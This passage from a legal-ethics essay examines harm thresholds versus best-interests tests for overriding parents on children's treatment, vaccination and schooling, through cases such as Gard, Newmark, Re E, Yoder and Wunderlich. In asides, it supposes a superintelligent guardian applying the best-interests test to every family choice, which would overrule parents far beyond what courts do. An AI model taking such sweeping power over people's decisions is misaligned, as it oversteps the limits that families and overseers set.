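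The bioethicist Birchley (2015) argues in *Harm is all you need?* that "harm" is as vague as "best interests". He cites four English cases in which childless couples had paid for fertility treatment at African clinics and came home with babies who were not genetically theirs. All the couples seem to have believed that the babies were genetically their own, and all looked after them very well. One judge found that a child was at risk of harm from growing up with a false story about his birth, and permanently removed him. In two of the other cases, the press reported that the couple could keep the baby. Defenders of a threshold mostly concede that it is vague. The American paediatrician Douglas Diekema, who ties harm to a child's basic needs, objects to the best interests test more because he thinks it is the wrong test for deciding when the state may step in than because it is vague. Two tests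 can also be equally vague and still set very different standards. "Tall" and "very tall" are both vague, for example, but fewer people are very tall.

Birchley's other objection is that "harm" implies blame. He notes that in recent cases English judges have avoided the word when parents refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. He thinks "best interests" lets a court overrule loving parents without condemning them. Katie Gollop, the hospital's barrister in the Gard appeal, has similarly argued that a harm threshold would force doctors to portray parents' choices as harmful to get a hearing.

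The English care cases about medical treatment support this worry. Neefjes found eight, in which local authorities had used evidence such as missed appointments and parents' mental health and relationships. The judges accepted the medical evidence and found the threshold crossed in all eight, even where that evidence was only an opinion. In one case, the parents of a tube-fed child wanted to use blended ordinary food. There was no evidence that it was worse than commercial feed, but the judge ordered commercial feed because the child's doctor preferred it. However, a harm threshold could omit the question of whether parents have behaved reasonably. The Dutch and German thresholds concentrate on the harm to the child instead.

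Auckland and Goold also argue from consistency that if the state must prove significant harm before taking a child into care, it should have to prove as much before overruling parents about treatment. Archard and colleagues answer that a care order can change the parents' whole legal relationship with their child, often for years, whereas a medical ruling concerns the treatment of a child whom the parents brought to the doctors. This answer is convincing for an operation or a course of drugs but weak for withdrawing life support, which has more permanent consequences than any care order. The distinction would also be a poor safeguard against a superintelligent guardian, which could leave every child at home and still make many separate decisions about each one's medicine, diet and education.

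English criminal law allows doctors to injure a patient's body only in the course of "proper medical treatment". Archard and colleagues also argue that treatment may not be proper if it is not in a child's interests, even if it does not cause significant harm. A threshold could therefore put pressure on doctors to provide treatment that the law does not clearly permit, or to hand a patient over for it. They admit that prosecutions would be unlikely and that the argument does not apply when parents refuse treatment. Their argument also does not explain why a British court should prevent a willing doctor abroad from treating a child lawfully there.

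Their most serious objection concerns children who can neither benefit from treatment nor suffer from it. Under a strict threshold, parents could insist on keeping such a child on a ventilator indefinitely, and doctors could not take the case to a judge. Whether that is a bad result depends partly on one's view of the value of life without awareness, and some parents would see it as the purpose of the reform. Victoria Butler-Cole, the barrister for Charlie's guardian, expects that judges would prevent it by interpreting "harm" broadly enough to keep deciding these cases. If she is right, judges would go on doing roughly what they do now, despite the threshold.

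### What courts have done under each test

Neefjes's study is the best evidence on whether a harm threshold would change much. She compared England and Wales with the Netherlands and Germany, where courts have applied one to decisions about children for more than a century. She searched for reported judgments from January 1990 to July 2022 in which parents refused treatment that doctors had proposed, and found 25 in England and Wales, 13 in the Netherlands and 10 in Germany.

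Judges overrode the parents in 30 of 32 cases about life-saving treatment, and in 12 of 14 cases about other treatment. Neefjes concludes that the outcomes are similar under either test, probably because the cases that reach court involve such serious harm.

Her figures do not quite add up. The three countries have 48 cases, but 32 and 14 make only 46, and elsewhere she counts 16 cases about treatment that was not life-saving. The 16 include requests to prohibit treatment, while the 14 are described as refusals, which might explain the missing two, though she does not say so. (She also gives 21 out of 25 as 85%, when it is 84%.) The missing cases do not matter much, because even if the parents won both, judges overrode parents in seven of every eight cases.

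The parents won four times.

- *Re T* (England, 1997) concerned a child who needed a liver transplant to survive. The Court of Appeal decided that it was not in the child's best interests. The mother opposed the operation because of its burdens, and she would have had to stay in England to care for the child while the father lived and worked abroad.
- A German court in 2007 considered a four-year-old girl in a persistent unconscious state, with painful muscle spasms that doctors could relieve only by deep sedation. Her parents wanted to stop tube-feeding and let her die at home with a palliative care specialist. The lower court held that this crossed the harm threshold, but the appeal court disagreed.
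- In another German case, in 2019, deaf parents refused a cochlear implant for their youngest child. The court weighed the harm of not hearing against the many hours that the child would have to spend away from home learning to speak, and found that the refusal did not cross the threshold.
- A Dutch court in 2010 refused to order a kidney transplant for a child who was stable on dialysis. The main aim was to prevent heart disease in adulthood, so the operation could wait until the child was old enough to decide.

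*Re T* shows that a court can defer to parents without any threshold. One of the judges said that a child's best interests include an expectation that parents will make the difficult decisions, a passage McFarlane later quoted in the Gard appeal. But the case looks like an outlier, because an English court has since overridden parents' wishes to order a bone marrow transplant, a treatment that is also invasive and demands a lot from the family.

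The parents in the German implant case succeeded for some of the same reasons as Lee Larson in Michigan, but they might have lost in the Netherlands. German law considers a child's physical, mental and spiritual well-being, while the Dutch threshold for medical treatment considers only health, so a Dutch judge could not have given the same weight to family life. How a law defines harm can therefore matter as much as whether it has a threshold. The Dutch transplant ruling did more for the child's future freedom to choose than for the mother's authority. She had refused the transplant because she believed a miracle would cure her child. Neefjes thinks an English court would probably have ordered the operation.

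Three of the four successes came under a harm threshold. By Neefjes's counts, three of 23 families succeeded in the Netherlands and Germany, compared with one of 25 in England and Wales. These numbers are much too small to show whether a threshold helps parents.

A harm threshold could determine whether a court may hear a dispute at all, as section 31 in effect does in care proceedings. If the harm were too small, the parents' decision would stand. This would keep some cases out of court, mainly those in which treatment is unlikely to work or the child cannot suffer. Alternatively, the court could hear every dispute and use harm as the standard for its final decision. Neefjes expects this to leave most outcomes unchanged, except perhaps where treatment can wait until adulthood.

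She gives two English examples of treatment with doubtful prospects. In one, an experimental treatment offered a child with leukaemia about a 10% chance of cure, and the mother wanted it but the father did not. In the other, doctors thought the choice between palliative care and surgery to continue dialysis was evenly balanced, but the parents refused surgery because they preferred prayer. Neefjes thinks the doctors went to court because the parents' reasoning made them uneasy. If the same parents had refused because of the pain of surgery, perhaps nobody would have gone to court. A threshold based only on harm would have treated both refusals alike.

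The study's main limitation is that it covers only reported cases. None of the three countries publishes the total number of court decisions about children's treatment, and German district courts seldom report theirs. More importantly, a threshold might have its largest effect on disputes that never reach court because doctors give way, knowing they could not prove harm. The study could not detect this. It also provides little direct evidence about *Gard*, because it covers parents who refused treatment rather than parents who demanded it. Dutch and German courts have no equivalent of the inherent jurisdiction, so they cannot rule on a disagreement about withdrawing life support unless the parents' decision crosses the harm threshold. Neefjes predicts from other cases that a threshold would change few English decisions about withdrawing life support.

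English doctors filter disputes before they reach a judge. According to Archard and colleagues, most disagreements end in discussion, and second opinions, ethics committees or mediation resolve some of the rest. Butler-Cole says that doctors tend to go to court only when they strongly believe that the parents' choice would be completely contrary to their duty to the child. So although the best interests test has no threshold, in medicine it is mostly applied to extreme cases. This is due more to doctors' reluctance and the cost and publicity of going to court than to the test itself. A superintelligent guardian that could easily examine every family's decisions would not filter cases this way unless somebody designed it to. If it applied the best interests test to everything it saw, it would overrule parents about ordinary choices that no hospital would take to court.

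### Charlie's Law

Charlie's parents later campaigned for Charlie's Law, and Alfie Evans's supporters campaigned for a similar Alfie's Law. The proposals would replace the best interests test with a significant harm test and ensure that families are offered mediation. Neefjes also discusses a narrower proposal to give parents time to arrange treatment elsewhere after a court has allowed a hospital to withdraw life support.

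Parliament did not change the test, but the Health and Care Act 2022 required the government to arrange a review of the causes of these disputes. The government commissioned the review from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body. Its 2023 report considered the harm threshold only briefly and, according to Archard and colleagues, found no compelling reason to adopt it. Archard and colleagues wrote in December 2023 that all the legislative proposals so far had "come to nought". Neefjes, writing the same month, found no consensus either for letting parents decide when another doctor offers treatment or for giving them time to arrange it. Parents did become able to get legal aid in August 2023 if a hospital applies to withdraw or withhold life-sustaining treatment from their child.

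## Parents who refuse treatment: blood transfusion, chemotherapy and vaccination

Unlike Charlie Gard's parents, who wanted more treatment than his doctors would give, some parents end up in court because they want less than doctors recommend, often for religious reasons. American judges deciding these cases have drawn on a 1944 ruling about a girl who distributed religious magazines.

### From child labour to blood transfusion

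Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, let her nine-year-old ward, Betty Simmons, preach with her and hand out literature. Massachusetts did not let girls under 18 sell periodicals in public places, and its courts convicted Prince of helping Betty break that law. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), where Justice Rutledge wrote that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but not "to make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose.

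The child in *Prince v. Massachusetts* faced nothing close to martyrdom. Justice Rutledge held that a state may restrict parents' control over their children to protect "the general interest in youth's well being", for example by requiring school attendance. Under this power, called *parens patriae*, the state acts as a parent to people who cannot protect themselves. Taken alone, Rutledge's wording would support far more intervention than a harm threshold allows.

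Judges have used the power more narrowly in medicine. In *Newmark v. Williams*, a Delaware case about chemotherapy, Justice Moore (1991) cites rulings going back to 1952 in which American courts ordered blood transfusions for children whose parents objected on religious grounds. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids accepting blood. Courts in Illinois and New Jersey added that the parents would have had a strong argument if the transfusion itself had put the child in significant danger.

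### Diekema's eight conditions

Douglas Diekema, the American paediatrician who thinks best interests is the wrong test for state intervention, believes that courts mostly apply a harm threshold already, whatever they call it. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, points out that nobody requires parents to choose the best available school, or to leave their children at home rather than drive them along on a trip to buy coffee. He would let the state force treatment on a child only if all of these conditions hold:

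1. The parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so someone must act immediately to prevent it.
3. The treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy and is therefore likely to work.
5. The treatment does not also put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits over burdens is significantly better than that of the parents' choice.
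6. No other option would prevent serious harm while intruding less on the parents and being more acceptable to them.
7. The state would intervene in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

A transfusion that is nearly certain to save a child's life easily meets these conditions. Diekema would treat parents who refused it for fear of contaminated blood the same way he would treat Jehovah's Witnesses. The second and sixth conditions mainly affect how doctors proceed. If there is time, doctors should look for a bloodless treatment, or discuss the case with church elders, before they ask the state to intervene.

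Jehovah's Witness parents could object that Diekema's test leaves out the harm they fear most, the loss of salvation. Diekema says that this is not a trivial consequence, and he criticises the best interests test because it gives a court no way to decide whose idea of the child's good should prevail. His own test has the same problem. If the parents are right about God, the transfusion does the greater harm. A court cannot check this, and if it accepted such claims, it would have to let parents refuse anything. That is a good practical reason to count only harms that people of different faiths can recognise, but a threshold that counts only those harms is not neutral between the parents and the doctors.

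### Chemotherapy with a 40% chance

Colin Newmark was three when doctors in Delaware found that he had Burkitt's lymphoma, an aggressive cancer. His parents were Christian Scientists, who rely on prayer instead of medicine for most illnesses. They had agreed to surgery for a blocked intestine because they regarded it as "mechanical", but refused chemotherapy. Colin's cancer specialist expected him to die within six to eight months without chemotherapy. With it, she gave him a 40% chance of living for two years after treatment without the cancer returning.

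Doctors planned to give Colin maximum doses of at least six drugs in cycles. Each cycle would bring him close to death, and the doctors would then wait for him to recover enough for the next. His kidneys might fail, and he might need radiation that would probably make him sterile. The specialist also wanted him to live with a foster family after the first phase, because she did not trust his parents to watch for infections. A family court gave the state custody, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in September 1990. Colin died soon afterwards.

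Moore compared the case with five others in which parents had objected to some part of a child's cancer treatment.

| Case | Chance of success | What the court considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1978 | "Substantial" chance of cure | Mild drugs with minor side effects | Treatment |
| Tennessee, 1983 | At least 80% for temporary remission, 25–50% for long-term cure | No evidence about how harsh the chemotherapy was | Treatment |
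| Ohio, 1986 | At least 60% | Removal of an arm and part of the shoulder | Treatment |
| California, 1987 | 60% | Scans and other monitoring, with minimal risk | Monitoring |
| New York, 1990 | 75% for short-term remission, 25–30% for cure | Parents objected only to blood transfusions | Treatment |
| Delaware, 1990 | 40% for two-year survival | Near-fatal chemotherapy and foster care | Parents' refusal stands |

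Colin's case combined poor odds with a treatment that could itself have killed him. The odds alone do not explain these results, because the children in Tennessee and New York may have been no more likely to be cured than Colin. The burden of treatment alone does not explain them either, since losing an arm is a terrible thing to impose on a child. Moore's principle was that the state's interest in forcing treatment shrinks as the risks grow and the benefits fall.

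By Diekema's conditions, Colin was clearly at risk of serious harm, chemotherapy was the only proven treatment, and a delay of more than a few days would have reduced his chances. Whether the state should have intervened depends on the fifth condition. If ten children like Colin had chemotherapy, about four would be alive and free of cancer two years later, while about six would die, many after months of suffering in hospital or foster care. Without it, all ten would die within months. Many parents would choose chemotherapy on those odds, but it is hard to call refusing it neglect. Moore went further and wrote that staying with his parents served Colin's best interests. That claim is much harder to defend, because chemotherapy offered him a 40% chance of survival.

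Diekema is a little generous in praising the court for considering the harm to Colin and not his parents' religion. Delaware law said that a child was not neglected solely because an accredited practitioner was treating him by prayer, and Moore cited this exemption as evidence of the state's policy. But he also doubted that it was constitutional, since it seemed designed mainly to benefit Christian Scientists.

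In both the transfusion cases and Colin's, the child would probably die without the treatment. When the condition is less serious, American courts have usually sided with the parents, as they did when Martin Seiferth's father refused surgery for Martin's cleft palate. Pennsylvania's highest court likewise refused to order spinal surgery in 1972. Such operations can often wait, and the child may later be able to decide. English, Dutch and German judges also give great weight to how serious the condition is, and *Re T* is one of the very few cases in Neefjes's study in which parents could refuse life-saving treatment.

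Because the test depends on a treatment's chance of success and its burden on the child, better medicine reduces parents' discretion even if the threshold stays the same. If doctors could have offered Colin a gentle drug with a 95% chance of success, his parents would almost certainly have lost the case. A superintelligent guardian that developed much better treatments would have grounds to override many more refusals while applying Diekema's conditions faithfully. It might also find more bloodless treatments and other compromises, so that fewer families came into conflict with it.

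### When the child refuses too

Colin overheard talk about chemotherapy at the hospital and feared it would "kill" him. Moore noted that the fear was not unjustified but did not treat it as decisive. Judges have to take a teenager's refusal far more seriously.

In England, the House of Lords held in *Gillick* (1985) that children under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they are mature and intelligent enough to understand fully what it involves. Lawyers call this Gillick competence. From 16, young people have a statutory right to consent. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) cites a ruling that Gillick competence is no longer relevant to medical decisions from that age.

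Neither rule gives a child the final say over refusing treatment. Parents cannot override a 16-year-old's consent, but the statute does not cover refusal, so the High Court can use its inherent jurisdiction to order treatment in the young person's best interests. University Hospital Southampton's *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood* calls it a paradox that the law grants young people capacity but denies them the right to refuse life-saving treatment. The law makes some sense if its purpose is to protect life, because a child who consents is usually accepting what doctors recommend, and a mistaken refusal is more dangerous than mistaken consent. But competence then protects the child's decision mainly when the doctors agree with it.

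In *Re E*, which Mr Justice Ward decided in 1990 and the law reports published in 1993, a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness and his parents refused blood. There was a strong risk that he would die without it. Goold (2021) opened a lecture with facts that match the case. A boy of 15 years and 10 months had leukaemia, and conventional drugs offered an 80% to 90% chance of full remission but required transfusions. The hospital gave him an alternative with a 60% chance instead, and two weeks later it was not working. Ward authorised the transfusions and, in an echo of *Prince*, said that a court should be "very slow to allow an infant to martyr himself". ("Infant" is an old legal word for anyone under age.)

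The Court of Appeal approved that decision in *Re W* (1992), which concerned a 16-year-old with anorexia. Lord Justice Balcombe said that judges should have a "strong predilection" to follow the wishes of a competent 16- or 17-year-old, but could override a refusal that would "in all probability" lead to death or severe permanent injury. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?*, courts came to override such refusals almost always.

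The Los Angeles Times' *Connecticut teen fighting state justices' ruling on forced chemotherapy* (2015) reports that in 2013, 17 American states had provisions that let mature minors consent to treatment in some instances. Connecticut was not one of them, and its best-known case concerned Cassandra C., who was 16 when doctors diagnosed her with Hodgkin's lymphoma. GBH's *Are Teenagers Capable of Making Life or Death Decisions* (2015) puts her chance of survival at 85% with chemotherapy, and her doctors said she would die without it.

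*In re Cassandra C.* (Chief Justice Rogers, 2015) describes months of missed appointments and unanswered calls. Cassandra's mother doubted the diagnosis and described chemotherapy as poison. A judge let Cassandra live at home if the family cooperated with her doctors. She started treatment but then ran away, and another judge put the state in charge of her medical decisions. Duke Science & Society's *Connecticut teen fighting state justices' ruling on forced chemotherapy* reports that she later said staff had strapped her to a bed and sedated her, and that she woke up with a port in her chest for the drugs. The state's highest court upheld the order in January 2015, less than nine months before she turned 18. It found that she was not mature "under any standard", so it did not have to decide whether a mature minor could have refused.

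### A very small risk

The rulings in *Re E* and Cassandra's case are easier for a court to justify, because the young person was likely to die without treatment and the treatment was likely to work. In *E and F* (2021), two Jehovah's Witnesses in England faced a much smaller risk. E, aged 16 years and 8 months, needed her appendix removed. Patel, Gardner and Kelly (2022), in *The Inherent Jurisdiction and Serious Medical Treatment*, put her chance of a bleed requiring a transfusion at roughly one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. F, aged 17 years and 5 months, had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident and might have bled suddenly later. Both were competent and refused blood. High Court judges declared that doctors could lawfully give it in an emergency, though neither needed it.

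They appealed, arguing that courts should presume in favour of a competent young person's decision unless it would probably cause death or serious harm. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Sir Andrew McFarlane saw no presumption in *Re W* for the young person's view. *E & F (Minors)* (2021), a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, sets out the court's three stages. The judge establishes the facts, decides whether it is necessary to intervene now, and then assesses the young person's welfare by balancing "the preservation of life and personal autonomy".

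This result is hard to reconcile with Balcombe's words, since E's refusal would in all probability have done her no harm. The best answer is that the order was conditional. It would override her refusal only if she bled, when death might be close and there would be no time to go to court. McFarlane distinguished between the probability of an event and the seriousness of its consequences, and the order dealt with the consequences. But almost any operation carries some remote risk of a fatal bleed, so on this reasoning a competent 17-year-old's refusal would never count for much in surgery.

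In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)* (2024), Mr Justice Cobb let a Jehovah's Witness aged 17 years and 7 months refuse a blood transfusion. J needed surgery to clear a blockage that was damaging his kidney. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and could not recall giving a transfusion. J told the court that he would feel "violated" if he woke up and learned that he had received blood. Cobb called the decision "extremely finely balanced". He was satisfied that the views were J's own, and he noted that J had some experience of death because he had supported a dying school friend. The operation went well.

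J was only two months older than F. F's injury may have been more dangerous, but the difference in outcome seems to owe a lot to how each judge weighed the same two factors. Cobb also noticed that the prospect of being overridden could push J towards a more dangerous plan. J said that if doctors might give him blood against his will, he would have only a temporary drainage tube fitted and leave the main operation until he was 18. His surgeons did not recommend this, because the main operation would then carry a higher risk of bleeding.

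The child's view should affect the threshold for intervention. Treatment is more of a burden on a child who resists it, so forcing chemotherapy on a 17-year-old who runs away is worse for her than treating one who accepts it. The child's view also weakens the case for anyone else deciding, which Noggle bases on a young child's inability to look after her own future. But a teenager who has only known one faith may be repeating her parents' beliefs, and a judge who meets her for an afternoon may not be able to tell. Death would also end all her later choices, which gives judges a reason to protect what Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future. On balance, overriding a refusal is easy to defend when death is likely and a proven treatment would prevent it. When the danger is as remote as E's, a competent 16-year-old has a strong claim to decide for herself.

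### Vaccination

Refusing a routine vaccine usually exposes a child to much less risk than refusing chemotherapy. Diekema argues that his conditions would rarely justify overriding parents to protect their child with a vaccine, because in a well-vaccinated community the danger to the child is neither great nor imminent. The exceptions would be an epidemic, or a deep, dirty wound in a child without tetanus immunity, and even then the state could give only the vaccine needed for that emergency. If quarantine would protect the child, the state should seriously consider that first.

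Parents can have a rational reason to refuse a vaccine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it causes a serious reaction in one child in a million. While nearly everyone else is vaccinated, an unvaccinated child might have a one in two million chance of serious illness, so refusing is slightly safer. If thousands of parents refuse, the disease returns and the chance might rise to one in 10,000. A best interests test applied to one child at a time would approve each refusal until herd immunity was lost.

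A state that requires vaccination therefore needs another justification, the protection of other people. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Czech duty to vaccinate children against nine diseases. Czech authorities had fined Pavel Vavřička about €110 for not vaccinating his two children, and nursery schools had turned away other families' unvaccinated children. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, found by 16 votes to one that there was no violation of the right to private life. It relied on social solidarity, meaning that people for whom vaccination poses little risk should accept it partly to protect those who cannot be vaccinated. It also considered the best interests of children as a group as well as individually.

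The Czech authorities did not vaccinate anyone by force, which made the interference easier to justify. But excluding a child from nursery school puts much of the burden on the child, who did not make the decision. The solidarity argument also does not fit every vaccine on the list. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so a tetanus vaccine protects only the child who receives it.

In the United States, Rutledge remarked in *Prince* that a parent has no greater religious claim to refuse compulsory vaccination for a child than for himself. At the start of 2025, all but a handful of states nevertheless allowed religious exemptions from their school vaccination rules. West Virginia had never allowed them, but that January its governor ordered officials to accept religious objections. The state board of education told schools to keep enforcing the old rule, and the dispute went to court.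 In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced that the state would try to end all its vaccine mandates.

New York had moved in the opposite direction, abolishing its religious exemption in 2019 after a measles outbreak. A federal appeals court upheld the repeal when Amish schools and parents challenged it. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of a recent decision in favour of parents with religious objections to classroom books.

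A religious exemption conflicts with Diekema's seventh condition, which makes the parents' reasons irrelevant. An unvaccinated child can catch and spread measles just as easily whether the parents object because of scripture or something they read online. It is hard to see why a state should refuse other families the same exemption if it can tolerate the risk from religious ones. If the risk is too high to tolerate, the exemption leaves some children less protected because of what their parents believe.

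## Schooling: Amish children, home education and classroom opt-outs

The Amish families who challenged New York's vaccine rules could cite Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school before the legal leaving age. The children were healthy and well cared for. Wisconsin objected that they would miss up to two years of high school, so the judges had to decide how much it matters if an upbringing leaves a child with fewer choices as an adult.

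### Two years of high school

Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy refused to send their children to school after eighth grade. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* records that the children were 14 and 15, and that Wisconsin required parents to keep them in a public or private school until they turned 16. The state prosecuted the fathers, and a court fined them five dollars each. According to *The Accommodation Regime*, a chapter of an online law textbook, they lost twice in the lower courts before Wisconsin's highest court ruled for them. The US Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to none, with one justice dissenting in part.

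The parents accepted basic schooling because their children needed to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it would surround adolescents with values hostile to Amish belief at the age when they were supposed to learn the work of an Amish farm or household. Chief Justice Burger, who wrote for the Court, accepted evidence that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community.

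Wisconsin argued that it needed educated citizens who could support themselves. Burger answered that the Amish had lived apart for nearly three centuries, worked hard, obeyed the law and seldom relied on public welfare, and that their teenagers went on learning practical skills at home. He thought another year or two of school would add little to this. He also thought that few other religious groups could make such a convincing case, and that parents who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons could not make it at all. Under Diekema's rule for medicine, by contrast, the parents' reasons do not matter.

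Burger also had to deal with *Prince v. Massachusetts*, in which the Court had allowed the state to protect children's well-being in general. He read it more narrowly, as letting the state limit parents' decisions that endangered a child's health or safety or might place significant burdens on society, and Wisconsin had shown neither. This test is close to a harm threshold, and it made the case fairly easy.

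But a community can have an excellent record while some of its members lose out. *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, an encyclopedia article by Morgan (1986), explains that Justice White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that many Amish children leave when they grow up and have to make their way in the wider world. Burger answered that nobody had shown that those who left would become a burden on society, which is a very low standard to apply on a child's behalf. A man who leaves the Amish may support himself as a labourer when he would rather have been an engineer. Morgan also describes Burger as "much impressed by the Amish way of life", and it is hard to see why a child's claim to education should be weaker because judges admire her parents' community.

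Justice Douglas dissented in part. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, recounts Douglas's complaint that the Court talked a great deal about parents' power over education, although its recent cases had recognised that children have constitutional interests of their own. Frieda Yoder had testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. The Miller and Yutzy children had not testified, and he thought the state should hear them before granting an exemption. In an excerpt from his opinion (*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, on a University of South Carolina website), he warns that a child "harnessed to the Amish way of life" might have an entire life "stunted and deformed".

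Justice Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested the children disagreed with their parents. That is a weak answer, because nobody had asked two of the three. Still, Douglas's remedy might not achieve much. A 14-year-old who told a judge that she wanted to go to high school would then have to go home to parents who were in court to keep her out of it. If she said she did not want to go, her answer might simply reflect her upbringing. Martin Seiferth's judge faced the same problem when Martin repeated his father's fear of surgery.

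### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the best-known argument against the Yoder decision in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Only adults can exercise some rights, such as the right to choose a career, a spouse or a religion. Feinberg thought that children have these rights too, but that others must hold them in trust until the children are old enough to use them. Parents who overrule a six-year-old's choice of profession don't violate her right to choose one, but they can violate it in advance by making sure that she can do only one kind of work when she is 20.

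Applied to Yoder, the argument is that giving a child an education suited only to Amish life decides how she will live, when she should decide that herself as an adult. She could become a farmer's wife but would find it extremely hard to become a doctor or a lawyer. Burger had reasoned that two more years of school might be necessary for life in modern society, but not for life in an Amish community. Feinberg objected that this assumes the child would choose Amish life, which nobody yet knew. An English judge relied on a similar idea in Re G, a dispute between Hasidic parents over their children's schooling.

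Noggle argues for keeping a child's options open without relying on any view about rights. A child's concerns change so much that it is hard to tell which will last into adulthood. An adult who remembers desperately wanting something and later not wanting it at all can see the point of learning a wide range of skills, but a child usually cannot. So a prudent parent would prepare her child for more than one kind of life.

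The philosopher Claudia Mills made the most direct reply in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003). She argued that no upbringing can keep every option open, because a child's time and the parents' money are limited. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day will probably not become a gymnast, but if she tries a little of everything, she will probably become neither a violinist nor a gymnast. Every parent would therefore violate a right that forbids closing any options.

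Feinberg's defenders can answer that the right is a matter of degree. Reading and mathematics open far more options than they close, and steering a child towards music differs greatly from leaving her without the qualifications for most jobs. This is a good reply, but the question then becomes how open a future has to be, which is much harder to answer. It also makes Yoder a closer case, since the children had already had eight years of school and could sit high school examinations as adults.

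The other main reply is that some ways of life have to be learned young. Mills thought that sampling several religions as a child is a different experience from growing up inside one, and that a child who samples cannot simply have the other experience later. Burger made a similar point about the Amish, who have to learn their skills and habits during adolescence. Very few outsiders join the Amish as adults, so sending every Amish child to high school might close one future to open others. Noggle's account also lends this some support, because he thinks a person needs a fairly stable set of values to direct her own life, and a child has to get those from somewhere.

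Even so, the two losses are not equal. An Amish child who goes to high school for two years still lives with her family, attends their church and speaks their language, while a child who stays at home has much less contact with other ways of life. The need for early formation is a strong argument against sending children away from their communities, but a weaker one against a few hours of lessons a day. In Yoder, the argument's strength depended on the evidence that high school drew children away from the community.

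### Three weeks in a children's home

Dirk and Petra Wunderlich, a German couple in the state of Hesse, rejected compulsory schooling and taught their four children at home. They had no comparable exemption. Home schooling has been illegal in Germany since 1919, according to DW's *European court rules against German homeschooling family* (2019). The parents paid repeated fines from 2005, lived abroad for three years, and still refused to register the children for school when they returned in 2011.

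According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019), in September 2012 a family court transferred the right to decide on the children's schooling and place of residence to the youth office, the local child welfare authority. The family turned away officials who came to assess what the children knew. In August 2013 police helped to carry the children out of the house one at a time, and the youth office placed them in a children's home. They returned to their parents after three weeks, when the parents agreed to send them to school.

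The Frankfurt appeal court held that judges may withdraw parental authority only to protect children from significant danger, not to give them the best possible education. It found such danger in the four children's isolation. They belonged to no sports club or music school, one parent taught them all together for five hours a day including lunch, and the court thought the family system was "symbiotic". The lower court had said that even if they were learning enough, children needed school to become tolerant and able to stand up for their own views against a majority.

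The authorities also listed a criminal investigation into the hitting of one daughter, and did not think they could rule out a physical risk from the father. He did not help his case by telling officials that he considered children the "property" of their parents, almost exactly the attitude Mill had complained about. But further inquiry did not support the concern about physical risk, and the order to attend school never depended on it.

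When the youth office finally managed to test the children, it found their knowledge "not alarming". No one was keeping them from school against their will. The parents withdrew them again in June 2014. Two months later, the Frankfurt court restored the parents' right to decide where the children lived. The judges still regarded home schooling as a danger to the children, but only permanent removal would now ensure that they went to school, and the judges thought this would affect them more than being taught at home. The parents still faced prosecution.

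In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Germany had not violated the parents' right to family life. The court had accepted Germany's ban on home schooling in earlier cases because a state may try to integrate children and avoid "parallel societies". The judges said the authorities had acted reasonably on what they knew in 2013, and that the parents were responsible for the gaps in that knowledge because they had blocked the assessment. The judges also relied on the fact that the removal was short.

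It is fair to hold the parents responsible for the missing evidence about what their children knew. It is less clear that this justified carrying four children out of their home, since the courts had said that the children's knowledge was not the main issue. Foltzenlogel (2019), writing in *Wunderlich v. Germany* for a group that had intervened on the side of home schooling, regards the removal as a sanction on the parents. Events give this some support. The parents got their children back once they gave in, and when they later stopped cooperating, the same appeal court decided that removal was no longer proportionate.

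The state would probably have left the Wunderlichs alone under Mill's proposed public examinations, because these would have tested only what children had learned. Germany requires attendance because it also wants children to mix. A home-taught child might well grow up less tolerant than her neighbours' children, but a government that can remove children for this reason is deciding what sort of adults they should become.

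The Wunderlichs argued their case on family life rather than religion. Cranmer (2019), in *Homeschooling and Article 8 ECHR*, wonders why they did not also rely on the right to freedom of religion and belief, though he doubts it would have changed the result. In Yoder, a religious claim backed by a long-established community was essential. The cases are not opposites, since the Amish asked to skip two years of school and the Wunderlichs wanted to avoid it altogether. But most American states and England let parents do what the Wunderlichs did.

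### Home education in England

English law requires parents to see that their children receive a suitable full-time education, at school "or otherwise". Most parents have had no legal duty to tell the council that they are teaching a child at home, according to the Department for Education's impact assessment, *Children Not In School Register IA*. The *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, changes this by providing for registers of children who are not in school. It also gives councils a veto over some parents' decisions to take a child out of school.

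The veto covers children whom a council has placed in a special school. It also covers children about whom the council is making child-protection enquiries, or whom it is protecting after finding significant harm or a likelihood of it. Parents of children in this second group remain subject to the veto for five years after the council last took such protective action. When a parent of a child in either group applies to withdraw the child, the council must refuse if it considers school to be in the child's best interests, or if the arrangements for teaching the child elsewhere are unsuitable.

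Much as in a care case, the best interests test therefore applies only once a threshold is met, but this threshold is lower than the one in section 31. Councils make enquiries on reasonable suspicion of significant harm. Such suspicion was not enough for a care order in Re J, but under the new Act it lets officials decide where the child should be educated while the enquiry lasts. A disabled child in a special school can come under the veto without any suspicion of harm. The council makes the decision itself, and a parent who disagrees can take it to the government rather than to a court.

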